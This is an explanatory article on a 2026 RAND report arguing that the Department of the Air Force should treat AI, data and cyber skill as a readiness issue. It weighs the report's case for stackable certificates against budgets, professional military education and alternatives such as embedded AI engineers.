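# RAND's 2026 case for treating AI skill as an Air Force readiness issue

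## What do readiness, career fields and military education mean in the Air Force?

In August 2026, the research institute RAND argued that the US Department of the Air Force should treat skill with artificial intelligence as part of readiness across its critical career fields, rather than as a matter only for technical specialists, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026).

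### Readiness

The Department of War (the name the US government has used for the Department of Defense since September 2025) defines readiness as the ability of forces "to fight and meet the demands of assigned missions." This wording appears in the *Defense Primer* on readiness reporting, a short guide that the Congressional Research Service writes for members of Congress.

Officials use "readiness" in two senses, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defining Readiness* distinguished in 2017. In the broad sense, readiness is whether the military can do what the nation asks of it. Almost everything affects that, including how many people serve, what weapons they have and how well they train. In the narrow sense, readiness is how well today's force could perform with the equipment it has, which depends mostly on the state of training and the condition of the equipment.

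Readiness in the narrow sense competes for money with force structure (the size and make-up of the force) and modernization, which mostly means buying better weapons. General Stephen Wilson of the Air Force had the narrow sense in mind when he told Congress of "difficult tradeoffs between force structure, readiness, and modernization." A squadron with old jets, full crews, and plenty of flying time and spare parts is ready in the narrow sense, even if a better-equipped enemy would shoot the jets down. Replacing the jets would make the military readier in the broad sense, but only years later.

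Readiness in the narrow sense can conflict with readiness in the broad sense. After the First World War, General John Pershing, then Army chief of staff, was willing to accept less of the first to get more of the second. He argued for keeping many divisions organized and equipped but only partly trained, because he believed they would have been months ahead of the entirely new divisions the Army had to create in 1917.

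RAND's argument is easy to accept if readiness is defined broadly. The Department of War's instruction on "strategic readiness" lists ten dimensions, including human capital, which covers how the department recruits, trains, develops, promotes and retains its people. AI skill fits within that dimension, but so does any other useful skill, such as accounting. If readiness is defined narrowly, the claim is bolder, because it means that a unit whose members use AI tools badly is less able to carry out its present missions with its present equipment. RAND says that fluency with technology may increasingly have to count as "a core element of warfighter readiness," which is compatible with either definition.

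### Why the label matters

Federal law requires the military to run a uniform system for measuring readiness. Commanders report on their units, and the Defense Readiness Reporting System combines the reports so that senior leaders can see which units have the people, training and equipment for their missions. Congress gets a written report twice a year and a briefing in each of the other two quarters. According to the Congressional Research Service, the written report must cover readiness deficiencies, their causes and plans to fix them, including timelines, costs and any changes in law that would help.

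A shortage that counts as a readiness deficiency is therefore reported to lawmakers with a remedy and its cost, while a gap in education has no such regular route to them. But the law also requires measurement to be objective, accurate and timely, and AI skill may be hard to measure that way. In *The US military measures readiness. What about adaptability?*, Oliverio (2026) described the same difficulty with other qualities that defense experts expect to matter most in future wars, which are hard to define and even harder to quantify.

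Invoking readiness also helps the military win funding. In 2017 the Trump administration asked Congress for $24.7 billion in additional defense spending and called increasing readiness the first step in rebuilding the armed forces. Congress provided $12.5 billion and restricted the added readiness funds to uses such as training, depot maintenance and running bases. Yet the Air Force part of the request sought a larger increase for procurement, which buys equipment (8.3 percent), than for operations and maintenance, which pays for most training and repair (5.3 percent). The Congressional Research Service concluded that the request used "readiness" in both senses, and noted that there is no authoritative list of the budget lines that support it.

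"Readiness" is still used loosely. The Department of War's budget for fiscal year 2027 includes $190 billion for "core readiness," a concept that the Congressional Research Service could not find in law or in the department's other publications. The examples given are flying hours, training for large-scale combat, and maintenance. The Air Force has also asked for 8,900 more active-duty airmen, citing operational readiness as the main reason. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Budget Calls for More Airmen, More Guardians in 2027* reported that the posts would go particularly to maintainers and security forces.

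AI training would have to compete with other readiness needs. General John Lamontagne, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, described many of them to a Senate subcommittee in March 2026. He wrote in *Current Readiness of the Joint Force* (Lamontagne, 2026) that the most important thing the service does is "to fly and fix aircraft." He reported a shortage of 2,470 pilots and a goal of training 1,500 a year. He added that the service's top general was pressing commanders to have fighter pilots fly three times a week, which shows how a readiness concern can turn into training time. Lamontagne also covered physical fitness, spare parts, housing and childcare, but did not mention artificial intelligence.

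### The department and its people

The Department of the Air Force is one of three military departments within the Department of War. Its civilian secretary, Troy Meink, oversees two services. General Kenneth Wilsbach is chief of the Air Force, whose members are called airmen, and General Chance Saltzman is chief of the much smaller Space Force, whose members are called guardians. All three men signed the department's annual statement to Congress, *Department of the Air Force Posture Statement Fiscal Year 2027* (Meink, Wilsbach and Saltzman, 2026). The Air Force also has two reserve components, the Air Force Reserve and the Air National Guard, in which most members serve part-time.

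Budget figures from the Department of the Air Force give the military strength of each part:

| Component | Enacted, fiscal year 2026 | Requested, fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, active duty | 321,500 | 330,400 |
| Space Force | 10,400 | 13,200 |
| Air Force Reserve | 67,500 | 67,400 |
| Air National Guard | 106,300 | 107,400 |
| Total | 505,700 | 518,400 |

Officers command units, plan operations and pilot nearly all of the Air Force's crewed aircraft. The active-duty Air Force had 61,437 officers in September 2025 and expected 62,581 in 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 USAF & USSF Almanac* (2026). Enlisted members do most of the hands-on work, from repairing engines to guarding bases, and the senior ones supervise and train the rest. Enlisted members make up about four-fifths of the active force. Military OneSource's *2024 Demographics Profile* lists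 256,284 enlisted members and 65,082 officers for the Air Force and Space Force combined.

Warrant officers rank between the two groups. They are technical experts who stay close to their specialty and mostly do not move up into general command. The Air Force announced in February 2024 that it would bring them back. Civilian employees, who are not in the table, work alongside all of these groups in jobs such as engineer, analyst, mechanic and teacher.

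RAND would start with officers and warrant officers and consider enlisted members and civilians afterwards. That order delays consideration of most of the force and begins with the people with the most schooling. In the 2024 profile, 94 percent of active-duty officers held at least a bachelor's degree and more than half held an advanced degree, while fewer than 15 percent of enlisted members had a bachelor's degree or higher.

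### Career fields and specialty codes

A career field is a group of related military jobs, which the Air Force identifies by specialty codes. Code 14N, for instance, is for intelligence officers, who combine information from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals and brief commanders on what an enemy is doing. Code 21A is for aircraft maintenance officers, who lead the enlisted mechanics on a flight line. A further digit shows the holder's qualification level, so a 14N1 is at entry level and a 14N3 is fully qualified.

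The Air Force uses these codes to sort people into training, decide who can fill which post, and check whether it has enough people of each kind. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the Air Force Enlisted Skills Management System* (Lytell, Robson and colleagues, 2024) described them as the backbone of the service's job classification. It also reported growing doubts about whether a system built this way is flexible enough, now that the Air Force wants some enlisted airmen with skills that cross career fields and others with greater technical depth.

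Air Force specialty codes don't show who has AI skill. A maintenance officer who can judge when to distrust a software prediction of engine failure has the same code as one who cannot. The skill is also useful in many fields but is not the whole job in most of them, so it doesn't clearly belong under any one code.

Much of the responsibility for dealing with this falls to career field managers. Under the Department of the Air Force's policy directive on developing personnel, *Total Force Development and Management* (2024), they make sure each specialty has up-to-date training and education. The personnel chiefs of the two services set policy on how new skills are added to entry-level training, professional military education and other courses. The directive calls for such programs to be based on "valid requirements," so somebody has to establish what AI skills a field needs before there is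 a firm basis for spending its members' time on a course.

### Training and education over a career

The military distinguishes training, which prepares people for known tasks, from education, which prepares them to make judgments in situations no one can fully specify beforehand. Officers get both, at different times.

Officers first go through initial skills training, soon after they receive their commission. It teaches them their specialty and can last a few weeks, or well over a year for pilots. Air Education and Training Command is in charge of it in the Air Force, and Space Training and Readiness Command is the Space Force equivalent.

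Unit training begins at an officer's first operational base and continues through every later assignment to a unit. It includes supervised work on the job, practice flights, simulators and exercises. In one 2025 exercise, by Lamontagne's account, the Air Force moved more than 400 aircraft and 15,000 people to 50 locations across the Pacific, and several wings went through their formal combat inspections during it. Of all the kinds of training, this is the most directly connected to readiness in the narrow sense.

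Professional military education, or PME, is schooling in leadership, strategy and joint operations (those involving more than one service). Air Force officers typically attend it three times. Captains spend several weeks at Squadron Officer School early in their careers, within their first several years of service. Majors take the intermediate level after roughly a decade, and lieutenant colonels and colonels take the senior level some years later. The main Air Force schools for these two levels are Air Command and Staff College and Air War College, respectively, and their resident courses last most of a year.

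In-person places are limited. From the 2025–26 academic year, 60 percent of the top third of officers selected from each career field for intermediate schooling go to Air Command and Staff College in person, according to Air University's *Air Force announces IDE/SDE in-residence attendance change*. In December 2025 the Air Force widened the attendance window, so officers can attend intermediate schooling a year earlier and senior schooling a year later, according to its *Air Force announces changes to officer developmental education*.

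An officer may go five years or longer between PME courses, while AI tools change within months. A lesson on a particular system could be out of date before the officer has reason to use it, although a lesson on how to check a system's output would probably last longer. The directive does provide for shorter courses in between, called professional continuing education, which refresh or extend knowledge of a job. RAND's stackable certificates, short credentials that add up to a higher qualification, would resemble these courses, but RAND would also build them into PME.

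### RAND and Project AIR FORCE

RAND is a nonprofit research institute based in Santa Monica, California. It grew out of a project that the Army Air Forces, the Air Force's predecessor, set up at the end of the Second World War, and it has advised the Air Force ever since. Most of that advice comes from a division called Project AIR FORCE.

Project AIR FORCE is a federally funded research and development center, meaning a private organization runs it under a long-term agreement with a government sponsor. The sponsor, the Department of the Air Force, pays for the research and in return gets analysts who know the institution well and can work with data that outsiders rarely see. Such centers must work objectively and independently, and they may not compete with ordinary companies for federal contracts. RAND lists Project AIR FORCE studies on subjects including pilot shortages, the hiring of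 civilians, Chinese satellites and nuclear escalation.

Air Force funding has not kept RAND from unwelcome findings. In 2025 its researchers concluded that the Air Force had too few staff to carry out one of its central plans for a war with China or Russia and had not explained the plan well enough to its own people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airmen Confused and Understaffed for Elements of ACE, Report Says*. The Air Force has more influence over which questions RAND studies than over what it finds. After announcing a reorganization in February 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, commissioned a RAND study of skill gaps among active-duty airmen. Obis's *Air Force lacks critical skills in digital fluency, data analysis* lists digital fluency among those gaps. Researchers who start from skill gaps can learn a good deal about which skills are missing, but they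 are less likely to consider whether the money needed to fill those gaps would do more good if spent on spare parts.

RAND also has a modest interest in what it recommends. Its August report called for pilot programs and assessments of their results before any wide adoption of certificates, and RAND is paid to do studies of that kind. The advice is still sensible, since almost nobody has assessed stackable certificates in a military setting. But RAND's standing with the Air Force doesn't replace that evidence.

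## What did the RAND report recommend, and on what evidence?

RAND published its report on August 11, 2026. An Air Force Times article from the next day, which also ran in its sister publication Military Times, is the main source for what the authors wrote.

The report recommends that the Department of the Air Force invest in training on AI, data literacy (the ability to read, question and use data) and cyber-enabled operations, which rely on computer networks or act through them. Officers and warrant officers in the Air Force and Space Force would come first, and enlisted members and civilians might follow. People would take the training "just-in-time," shortly before they need the skill on the job. For example, an intelligence officer about to join a unit that uses software to find vehicles in satellite images would first learn what kinds of mistakes such software makes.

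RAND recommends delivering the training through stackable certificates. It expects these to give officers a measurable path to fluency with technology and let the department tailor training at lower cost.

### The recommendations

RAND advises the department to:

- create certificate programs for the career fields and mission areas that need technological skills;
- revise professional military education (PME) to include the certificates;
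- run pilot programs and assess their outcomes before introducing certificates at scale;
- assess whether continuing technical training fits within service members' primary duties, and how best to deliver it;
- consider changing promotion and assignment processes so that certificates count.

The proposal would limit certificates to the fields that need them rather than train everyone. Air Force Times did not name those fields, and the choice would greatly affect the total training time. The Air Force and Space Force had 65,082 officers in 2024. If a certificate took 40 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, training all of them would take 2.6 million hours, or about 1,300 working years. Training a fifth of them would take about 260 working years.

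Putting certificates into PME fits poorly with the just-in-time idea, because officers attend PME at set points in their careers, whatever job comes next. A major could finish a certificate at Air Command and Staff College and then spend years in a post where it isn't useful.

PME also has a different purpose from technical training. *Should U.S. Air Force Warrant Officers Attend Professional Military Education?* (Atkinson and Clague, 2025), another RAND report, described PME's objective as producing strategic warfighters who can lead in joint operations. It concluded that PME would not give warrant officers technical mastery. PME might prepare them to be mentors, advisers and team leaders, but they could get that training elsewhere. Much the same probably holds for technical certificates in general. PME is a better place to teach future commanders when to rely on an AI system's advice than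 to teach them how to clean a data set. The August report allows for both kinds of teaching, since its authors want airmen and guardians to "lead with" these technologies as well as work alongside them.

The RAND report describes warrant officers as a particularly good match for certificates. They could complete training on AI, cyber capabilities and other mission needs while staying in their units and doing their normal jobs. This would suit people who spend their careers close to one specialty. But warrant officers are already technical experts, so the case for them is the easiest to make, and it does little to show that a pilot or a logistics officer needs a certificate too.

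The report leaves open whether people have time for continuing technical training, and it asks the department to find out whether such training belongs within their primary duties. It would help to settle this before the pilot programs start, or to study it as part of them, because a certificate that people finish at home in the evening may produce different results from one for which a commander sets aside hours.

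RAND recommends only that the department "consider" changes to promotion and assignment, which it hopes would help keep talented people and support their careers. Shane (2024), in *DOD leaders often overlook officers' education in future assignments*, reported on an analysis of professional military education programs which found that officers' later leadership roles often made no use of the skills they had learned. Skills from a short certificate could go unused in the same way, as this can happen even after most of a year at a staff college.

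Officers may also change jobs less often. RAND's *Modeling Assignment Duration for the Department of the Air Force*, which the Air Force Personnel Center sponsored in fiscal year 2025, addresses how careers should adapt now that budgets demand fewer relocations. Longer assignments would give people more time to use skills they learned for their current job, but would give the service fewer chances to move a certificate holder to a unit that lacks the skill.

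### How far AI has changed warfare

The RAND report claims that AI, autonomy and cyber operations are shaping warfare, and concludes that fluency with technology may have to count as part of readiness. Because resources are tight, it favors targeted training over long courses and proposes certificates as the way to provide it.

Recent experience supports the starting point. In Operation Epic Fury, Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, used Anthropic's AI model Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the operation showed AI to be "at the heart of American warfighting."

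One command's use of Claude is good evidence that AI matters to the people who plan and direct operations, but weaker evidence about the rest of the force. Headquarters staff may use an AI tool every day while aircraft mechanics never do, so this evidence can't establish how many career fields need AI skill.

Researchers also know less about how AI will change fighting than about whether armed forces are using it. Research on the first question was still in its early stages when another RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), offered a framework and a preliminary assessment. The report recommended that the US military look for ways to use AI that take advantage of mass (large numbers), deception, mission command and cyber resilience.

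These uses would call for different skills. Under mission command, senior commanders set the aim and their subordinates decide how to achieve it. If AI makes that style of command more valuable, more junior officers will have to judge an AI system's output without a specialist beside them, which would strengthen the case for training across many fields. Mass might increase demand for people who can launch, supply and repair large numbers of drones. Some would need AI skill, but many would need mechanical or logistical training more.

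### From fluency to readiness

Air Force Times' headline was that the Air Force "should" regard AI as a readiness issue. The sentence it quoted from the report is more cautious, stating that fluency with technology "may increasingly need to be treated" as central to "warfighter readiness." "May" leaves open whether the department has to do this at all, and "increasingly" suggests a gradual change. The headline could reflect firmer language elsewhere in the report, but the quoted sentence is not a finding that the force is unready today because its members lack AI skill.

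The phrase "warfighter readiness" also shifts attention to the individual. The official definition of readiness is about whether forces can carry out their missions, and a unit can sometimes do that with a few skilled people in the right jobs. For example, an intelligence squadron might be ready even though most of its members are not fluent in AI, if three analysts on each shift know how to check the AI's work and everyone else passes doubtful cases to them.

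RAND considers this specialist model too narrow. The Air Force has been investing in it, and in April 2026 released a plan to recruit and retain AI professionals. Showing that the model is inadequate would require evidence that missions go worse when people outside the technical fields lack AI skill. Exercises could provide such evidence, for instance if untrained planners with good tools kept accepting bad recommendations that trained planners rejected. Air Force Times reported no evidence of this kind from RAND. It is plausible that AI's importance in war makes AI fluency part of readiness across critical fields, but at present this is an assumption.

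The Air Force had already used stronger language than RAND's. It wrote in Doctrine Note 25-1, quoted in Air University's *Data Literacy for All*, that "USAF personnel must be AI fluent to integrate its capabilities into operations." It defined an AI-fluent airman as one who can comprehend, interpret and navigate AI systems. In 2021, the department had made digital literacy a foundational competency for all personnel, alongside 23 others.

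Neither declaration solved the problem. The same Air University article called for a comprehensive data literacy strategy, and its author thought AI fluency was unachievable without one. RAND's earlier study of skill gaps also found digital fluency lacking. The August report therefore mainly adds the readiness label and a means of delivery. The label could have more effect than another competency on a list of 24, but only if commanders or budget officials act on it.

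### What scarcity implies

The RAND report sets its argument in "an era of constrained resources." The push for fewer relocations shows that this pressure is real, and it favors short courses for selected people over long courses for everyone. But scarcity is also an argument against adding any course, because a certificate takes hours that flying and maintenance already compete for.

The authors expect certificates to save money, but that depends on what the certificates replace. If an officer takes one at home base instead of a longer course elsewhere, the department saves travel, lodging and perhaps weeks of the officer's time. If the officer takes it on top of existing requirements, the department pays for the course and loses the working hours. Air Force Times reported no estimate of the savings. They could also differ by setting, since a certificate might replace an existing lesson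 in professional military education but would probably displace work in a unit.

### Why training, and why certificates?

Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reported that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine and permissions, as well as training, before they are comfortable with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The three depend on one another. Officers trained to supervise an agent can't do much with that skill if security rules keep the agent away from the data they work with. If the rules change before people have any training, the unit may gain a tool that nobody knows how to check.

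*Honchoing AI in the Air Force* (Sweeney, 2025), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, emphasized experts more than RAND did. Like RAND, Sweeney wanted AI to spread through the whole institution, in his case so that machines could take over simple, tedious tasks. One of his requirements was to embed AI engineers in the service. An engineer who works alongside a maintenance unit can automate its paperwork without first teaching everyone there how the software works.

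Engineers and AI literacy courses would probably work best together. Engineers need colleagues who can explain which tasks waste time and notice when a tool does those tasks wrong, and the courses would teach roughly those skills. Both would draw on the same limited budget, though. Certificates look like the better purchase if good tools sit unused because officers don't understand them, but they won't help much if units mainly lack people who can build and adapt tools. Air Force Times did not describe any comparison of the two options in the report.

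The evidence is thinnest for stackable certificates. RAND found a lack of assessments of them in military or government organizations, so it recommends pilot programs before any wide adoption. Air & Space Forces Magazine described certificates as a method borrowed from the civilian technology industry. A civilian programmer can show a certificate to many employers and may get a better job offer because of it. An officer has one employer, which decides where the officer works next, so much of the civilian incentive disappears unless promotion boards and assignment officers take certificates into account. RAND's advice to "consider" changing promotion and assignment processes may therefore matter more than its mild wording suggests.

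The claim that certificates make progress measurable is easier to accept, at least for counting who has finished which course. Specialty codes don't show AI skill, but a certificate in a personnel record could. The Air Force's Air Education and Training Command has a similar aim for digital badges, which are electronic records of a person's credentials. In *Digital Badging Initiatives*, the command said that badges would give supervisors "real and tangible information" about their people's talents, skills and achievements. But a badge shows only that someone completed a course and perhaps passed a test. The Air Force would need to measure separately whether that person would catch a bad AI recommendation during an exercise six months later.

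Air Force Times did not report how RAND reached its conclusions, who did the work or who paid for it. The subject would suit RAND's Project AIR FORCE, whose Workforce, Development, and Health program studies how the department can define, sustain and renew critical workforces, but that does not establish who sponsored the work.

RAND's statement about missing assessments implies that its researchers looked for some. Such a search can establish a gap in the evidence and find results from civilian programs, and interviews with airmen could reveal practical obstacles. Neither method could show that certificates make an Air Force unit better at its mission. Air Force Times mentioned no trial, survey or test results, so the recommendations appear to rest largely on expert judgment. That is enough to justify a small pilot program, and RAND recommends waiting for the pilot's results before going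 further.

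## Which career fields need AI skill, and how much do they need?

Airmen need to know how to judge an AI system's output only if they encounter it in their work. RAND's claim that this skill matters beyond technical specialists therefore depends on where the Air Force uses AI and how hard the output is to check.

### Where the Air Force used AI in 2026

The clearest example from combat remains Central Command's use of Claude in Operation Epic Fury, which is evidence mainly about headquarters staff.

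In *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI*, Collins (2026) listed uses in many other kinds of work, from air combat to promotion boards. But Collins used "deploying" loosely, and wrote for a trade site that was advertising tickets to a conference on the subject. One listed use was collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Anduril and General Atomics had won contracts to build them only in June, and the Department of War was still asking for nearly $1 billion to buy them in fiscal year 2027. A caption in the article described the Air Force as "experimenting" with AI in combat, cyber defense, logistics and personnel management.

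Changes to wargames are further off. A senior Air Force official said on November 30 that AI would transform them in the years to come (Losey, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, 2026).

| Area | What the AI does | Stage in 2026 | Jobs likely to receive its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and planning | Supports headquarters staff through Maven | Used in combat operations | Intelligence officers, planners |
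| Battle management | Proposes courses of action | Unclear: deployed or experimental | Air battle managers, commanders |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | Flies with crewed fighters | On order | Fighter pilots |
| Cyber defense | Helps apply "zero trust," the practice of continually checking every user and device on a network | Unclear: deployed or experimental | Cyber officers |
| Maintenance and supply | Predicts failures and shortages | Unclear: deployed or experimental | Maintenance and logistics officers |
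| Personnel | Screens and ranks records for promotion boards | Unclear: deployed or experimental | Board members, personnel officers |
| Wargaming | Expected to change how games work | A prospect | Game designers, planners |

These jobs go well beyond programming and data science, which supports RAND's case, but they don't show that whole career fields need training. Software that ranks records for a promotion board could affect every officer, but only the board members and their support staff have to judge its rankings, and they could learn what to look for in the week before the board meets. By contrast, the Air Force expects AI to let one fighter pilot manage several uncrewed aircraft, so every pilot who flies with them will have to know how they behave.

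The case for training nearly everyone is stronger in the Space Force. On a panel in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Transforming the Cyber Workforce*, Desiree Lorell described guardians' fluency with digital tools, cyber and data as "embedded in every single thing that we do." Lorell added that the service finds gaps using the military's cyber workforce framework, which lists work roles and the skills each one requires. Work roles are a more precise guide to who needs training than career fields, because two officers with the same specialty code can have very different amounts of contact with AI.

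### RAND's 2025 study of skill gaps

RAND's 2025 study *Identification of Potential U.S. Air Force Skill Gaps*, which Frank Kendall commissioned, compared the knowledge, skills and abilities of active-duty Air Force personnel with those they would need in a war against a rival of similar strength. The study also considered what difference closing each gap might make.

Obis reported that the study found gaps in digital fluency, multi-domain operations (which combine action in air, space, cyberspace and elsewhere), strategic decision-making, intelligence analysis, and collaboration with allies. The headline singled out digital fluency and data analysis. Digital fluency is broader than AI skill, and an airman who handles databases well may still believe a false statement from a chatbot. Closing the other gaps also takes time that could go to AI training, and a commander with one week to spare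 for education might reasonably spend it on working with allies. Because the study covered active-duty airmen, its findings may not apply to guardians, reservists or civilians.

It is hard to tell from Air Force records how large such a gap is. Experts told RAND for an April 2025 report, quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, that personnel databases do not track airmen's skills comprehensively, so the databases are little more help than specialty codes. A council of Air Force colonels also found that the service's manpower analysis agency had too little analytical capacity and limited data and technology, a problem that RAND's *A Selection of Implementable Actions* (2026) addressed.

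Researchers who lack good records have to ask people. Parker, the chief learning officer of Air Force Special Operations Command, used a survey to find out what education and training the command needed as technology changed.

Experts can notice problems that no database records, such as a planning team that ignores a useful tool because nobody understands it. They can also judge what a future war might require, which no existing records can show. They are much less reliable at estimating the size of a shortage. If 20 experts agree that airmen lack digital fluency, the Air Force still doesn't know whether 5,000 people need a course or 50,000, or whether logistics is worse off than intelligence. The experts may also agree because they have all heard the same predictions about AI. The Air Force would learn more by giving officers from several fields realistic AI output with known errors and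 counting how many each group catches.

### What three officers would have to catch

The following examples are constructed. They do not describe real incidents or particular Air Force tools, and the numbers are only for illustration.

An intelligence officer receives satellite images of 1,000 vehicles, in which software has marked suspected missile launchers. Only 10 of the vehicles are launchers. The software finds 90 percent of launchers but also marks 5 percent of the other vehicles, so it marks 9 launchers and about 50 other vehicles that the officer needs to rule out. An officer who hears "90 percent" might brief the commander on 59 launchers, when each marked vehicle has only about a 15 percent chance of being one. To avoid this mistake, the officer has to understand why false alarms outnumber real finds when the target is rare. Knowing how the enemy operates also helps, because the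 officer can then ask whether a launcher would sit in that spot without its support vehicles.

A maintenance officer receives a software forecast that a jet engine can safely run for another 100 hours before inspection. The software was trained on data from jets at dry inland bases, but this squadron has spent two months on a Pacific island. Salt air there corrodes parts faster, so the forecast is too optimistic. The officer probably already knows about corrosion, but an AI course could add the habit of asking which aircraft and conditions the data came from.

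A contracting officer, who buys goods and services for the Air Force, asks a language model to draft a memo explaining why a supplier's price for generators is fair. The draft compares the price with an earlier purchase and cites a regulation. But the earlier price included five years of repairs and the new one does not, and the regulation has changed since the model was trained. The officer needs to know that a language model can cite an obsolete rule in confident, polished prose, and has to check the draft against the earlier purchase record and the current regulation. Beyond that, the officer needs only ordinary knowledge of procurement to catch both errors.

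Most of what these officers need to know comes from their own professions. The AI part is small and differs by job, which favors short lessons for each field and fits RAND's wish to tailor the training. It is less clear that any of the three needs a series of certificates. An hour on false alarms, with practice on real images, might be enough for the intelligence officer. Someone who has to choose between detection systems, or set the confidence level at which the software marks a vehicle, would need much more statistics.

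Better tools could reduce the need further. Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) advised the department in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* to favor tools that fit existing workflows and need less training support, but warned that analysts' own skills might fade. Software that told the intelligence officer "about one in seven marked vehicles is a launcher" would replace part of a course. But someone would have to recognize that the figure was wrong anywhere launchers were rarer or more common than in the original images.

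### Broad literacy or specialist depth?

Before RAND's August report, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, had called for AI education for all Department of the Air Force personnel. Their *Digital Transformation in the Department of the Air Force* (2025) described an enterprise-wide shift to digital methods, including "digital twins," software models of a system that engineers maintain throughout its life. The department has also invested in specialists, including by reforming the officer and enlisted career fields that focus on data analysis and engineering, according to Air University. Its plan for an AI workforce closely followed new data and AI strategies that prioritized "warfighter readiness and training," according to MilitarySpot's *Air Force Building Up AI Workforce*.

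Sweeney, an Air Force officer, based his case for embedded engineers on the history of general-purpose technologies such as electricity. He argued that countries gained most from these technologies by spreading them through many industries, whether or not they had invented them. Spreading them required engineers who worked inside those industries, experimented in real conditions and reported back to researchers.

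To show how this might work in the Air Force, Sweeney imagined a new career field for AI engineers and described one assigned to a fighter squadron. The engineer first builds a scheduling program, because making the weekly schedule takes people away from mission planning, and later builds tools for drafting mission briefs and planning fuel. The engineer also looks for ways colleagues misuse the tools, much as a squadron's intelligence staff play the enemy to find weaknesses in a mission plan.

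One of Sweeney's examples suggests how engineers could make some training unnecessary. Four fighters are guarding a valuable aircraft, and two must stay with it while the other two refuel. Their tanker then moves. Suppose each fighter burns *b* pounds of fuel a minute, the tanker is *t* minutes away, refueling takes *r* minutes, and each fighter must keep *m* pounds in reserve. The second pair must wait for the first to refuel and return (2*t* + *r* minutes), then fly to the tanker (*t* minutes). Each fighter in the second pair therefore needs at least *b*(3*t* + *r*) + *m* pounds of fuel when the first pair leaves.

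With made-up values of 100 pounds a minute, 15 minutes to the tanker, 10 minutes to refuel and a reserve of 2,000 pounds, the answer is 7,500 pounds. If the tanker moves to 25 minutes away, the answer rises to 10,500 pounds, and the first pair must leave half an hour earlier. The arithmetic is simple but hard to do in a cockpit during a fight, so Sweeney would leave it to a machine. An engineer could also make the program warn pilots when the tanker's position is out of date, so they would need less training to catch that error.

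Sweeney also wanted one general to lead AI adoption for six to ten years. Commanders usually stay for two to four, and he quoted a former member of a joint command who said that after 18 months "you're a lame duck." His examples of long service include Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear reactor program for 33 years. These examples can't show how often a long-serving leader backs the wrong idea, because Sweeney chose them from successful innovations.

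AI engineers and leaders would be hard to retain. Sweeney cited a shortage of 1,142 fighter pilots in August 2024 as evidence that the Air Force struggles to retain skills that take years to build, and he called for competitive salaries and bonuses. A new career field might also be too small to offer a full career. Lytell and colleagues raised a related difficulty when they considered how large a field must be to sustain a technical track.

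Sweeney's plan competes with RAND's for money, but the two overlap. Sweeney expected embedded engineers to expose their colleagues to the technology as they worked, which could provide some of the AI literacy that RAND wants.

That won't help people who work far from an AI engineer. In a war with China, the Air Force plans to move small teams rapidly between airfields to make them harder to hit with missiles, and few of those teams would include an AI engineer. Someone at the airfield would have to decide whether to believe the AI's engine forecast. Broad AI literacy matters most there, but it would be one more demand on teams that are already short of people and, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, have unclear training standards.

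Sweeney's division of labor between people and AI is also out of date. He left complex judgments to people, relying partly on a 2021 book chapter by four serving officers. AI systems can now do much more complex work, which may make their errors harder to spot. Checking a proposed battle plan takes more knowledge of war than checking a schedule does, and a short AI course can't teach that knowledge.

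On this evidence, people in intelligence, operational planning and battle management most need substantial training. Fighter pilots will need it as uncrewed aircraft arrive. Most maintenance, contracting and personnel officers could probably manage with short lessons on the tools they use. This ranking is a judgment based on the kinds of AI output people in each job receive, since nobody appears to have measured how often they miss AI errors.

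### What operators and leaders lack

Tucker reported in September 2026 that AI agents require new doctrine. That doctrine could settle, for example, whether an airman must approve every step an agent takes or may approve a whole plan and then watch the agent carry it out. Until the Air Force decides, instructors can explain how agents fail but can't tell students when to let one act.

Barrett (2026) reported in *‘It’s not science fiction’* an expert's view that the Air Force must build trust in AI, along with concern about enemy agents that are fast, reckless and under less oversight. If those agents act within seconds, US personnel may not have time to check each decision their own agents make. They would have to set limits beforehand, such as which networks an agent may shut down without approval. Setting them would fall mostly to commanders and planners, which strengthens the case for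 teaching them how agents go wrong, even if they never operate one.

Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, put more weight on practice. He argued in July that simulations and exercises will be key to trust between operators and uncrewed combat aircraft, according to *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026). A course can explain how such an aircraft selects its route, but a pilot who has flown 50 simulated missions with one has seen the situations in which it selects a bad route.

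Kendall has also argued for handing work over to machines. "Let the AI do it," he said that same month, comparing machines with human operators (Stassis, *‘Let the AI do it’*, 2026). Where the machine is better at a task, a poorly trained supervisor who keeps stepping in will make the results worse.

More trust is therefore useful only when the system is reliable. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations and 95 are good. An operator who accepts them all lets 5 errors through. A suspicious operator who rejects 30, including 2 of the bad ones, still lets 3 errors through and loses 28 good recommendations. Training would help if it taught operators which recommendations to reject, but a survey of how much airmen trust AI would not show whether they had learned this.

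## What AI training does the Air Force already provide, and has it responded to the report?

The Department of the Air Force had already promised part of what RAND asked for. In April 2026, four months before the RAND report, it committed to a baseline of AI literacy for all personnel. In May, the Air Force's senior enlisted leader announced that training for every airman was coming. Neither promise included a start date or a published budget, and much of the training already available was short and general.

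### Orders from the Department of War

The April commitment followed a January 9 memorandum from Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordering the whole military to become an "AI-first" force. The memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), calls for the newest commercial models to reach the troops within 30 days of their public release. It also gave each service chief 30 days to appoint someone to lead AI integration. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

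The memorandum gave each service 60 days to submit a plan for hiring and developing AI talent, but it did not order training for everyone. Its passages on talent are mostly about attracting technical specialists. Hegseth also called for "AI fitness standards," by which he meant expectations for the institution, such as speed and data sharing. He did not list what an individual should be able to do.

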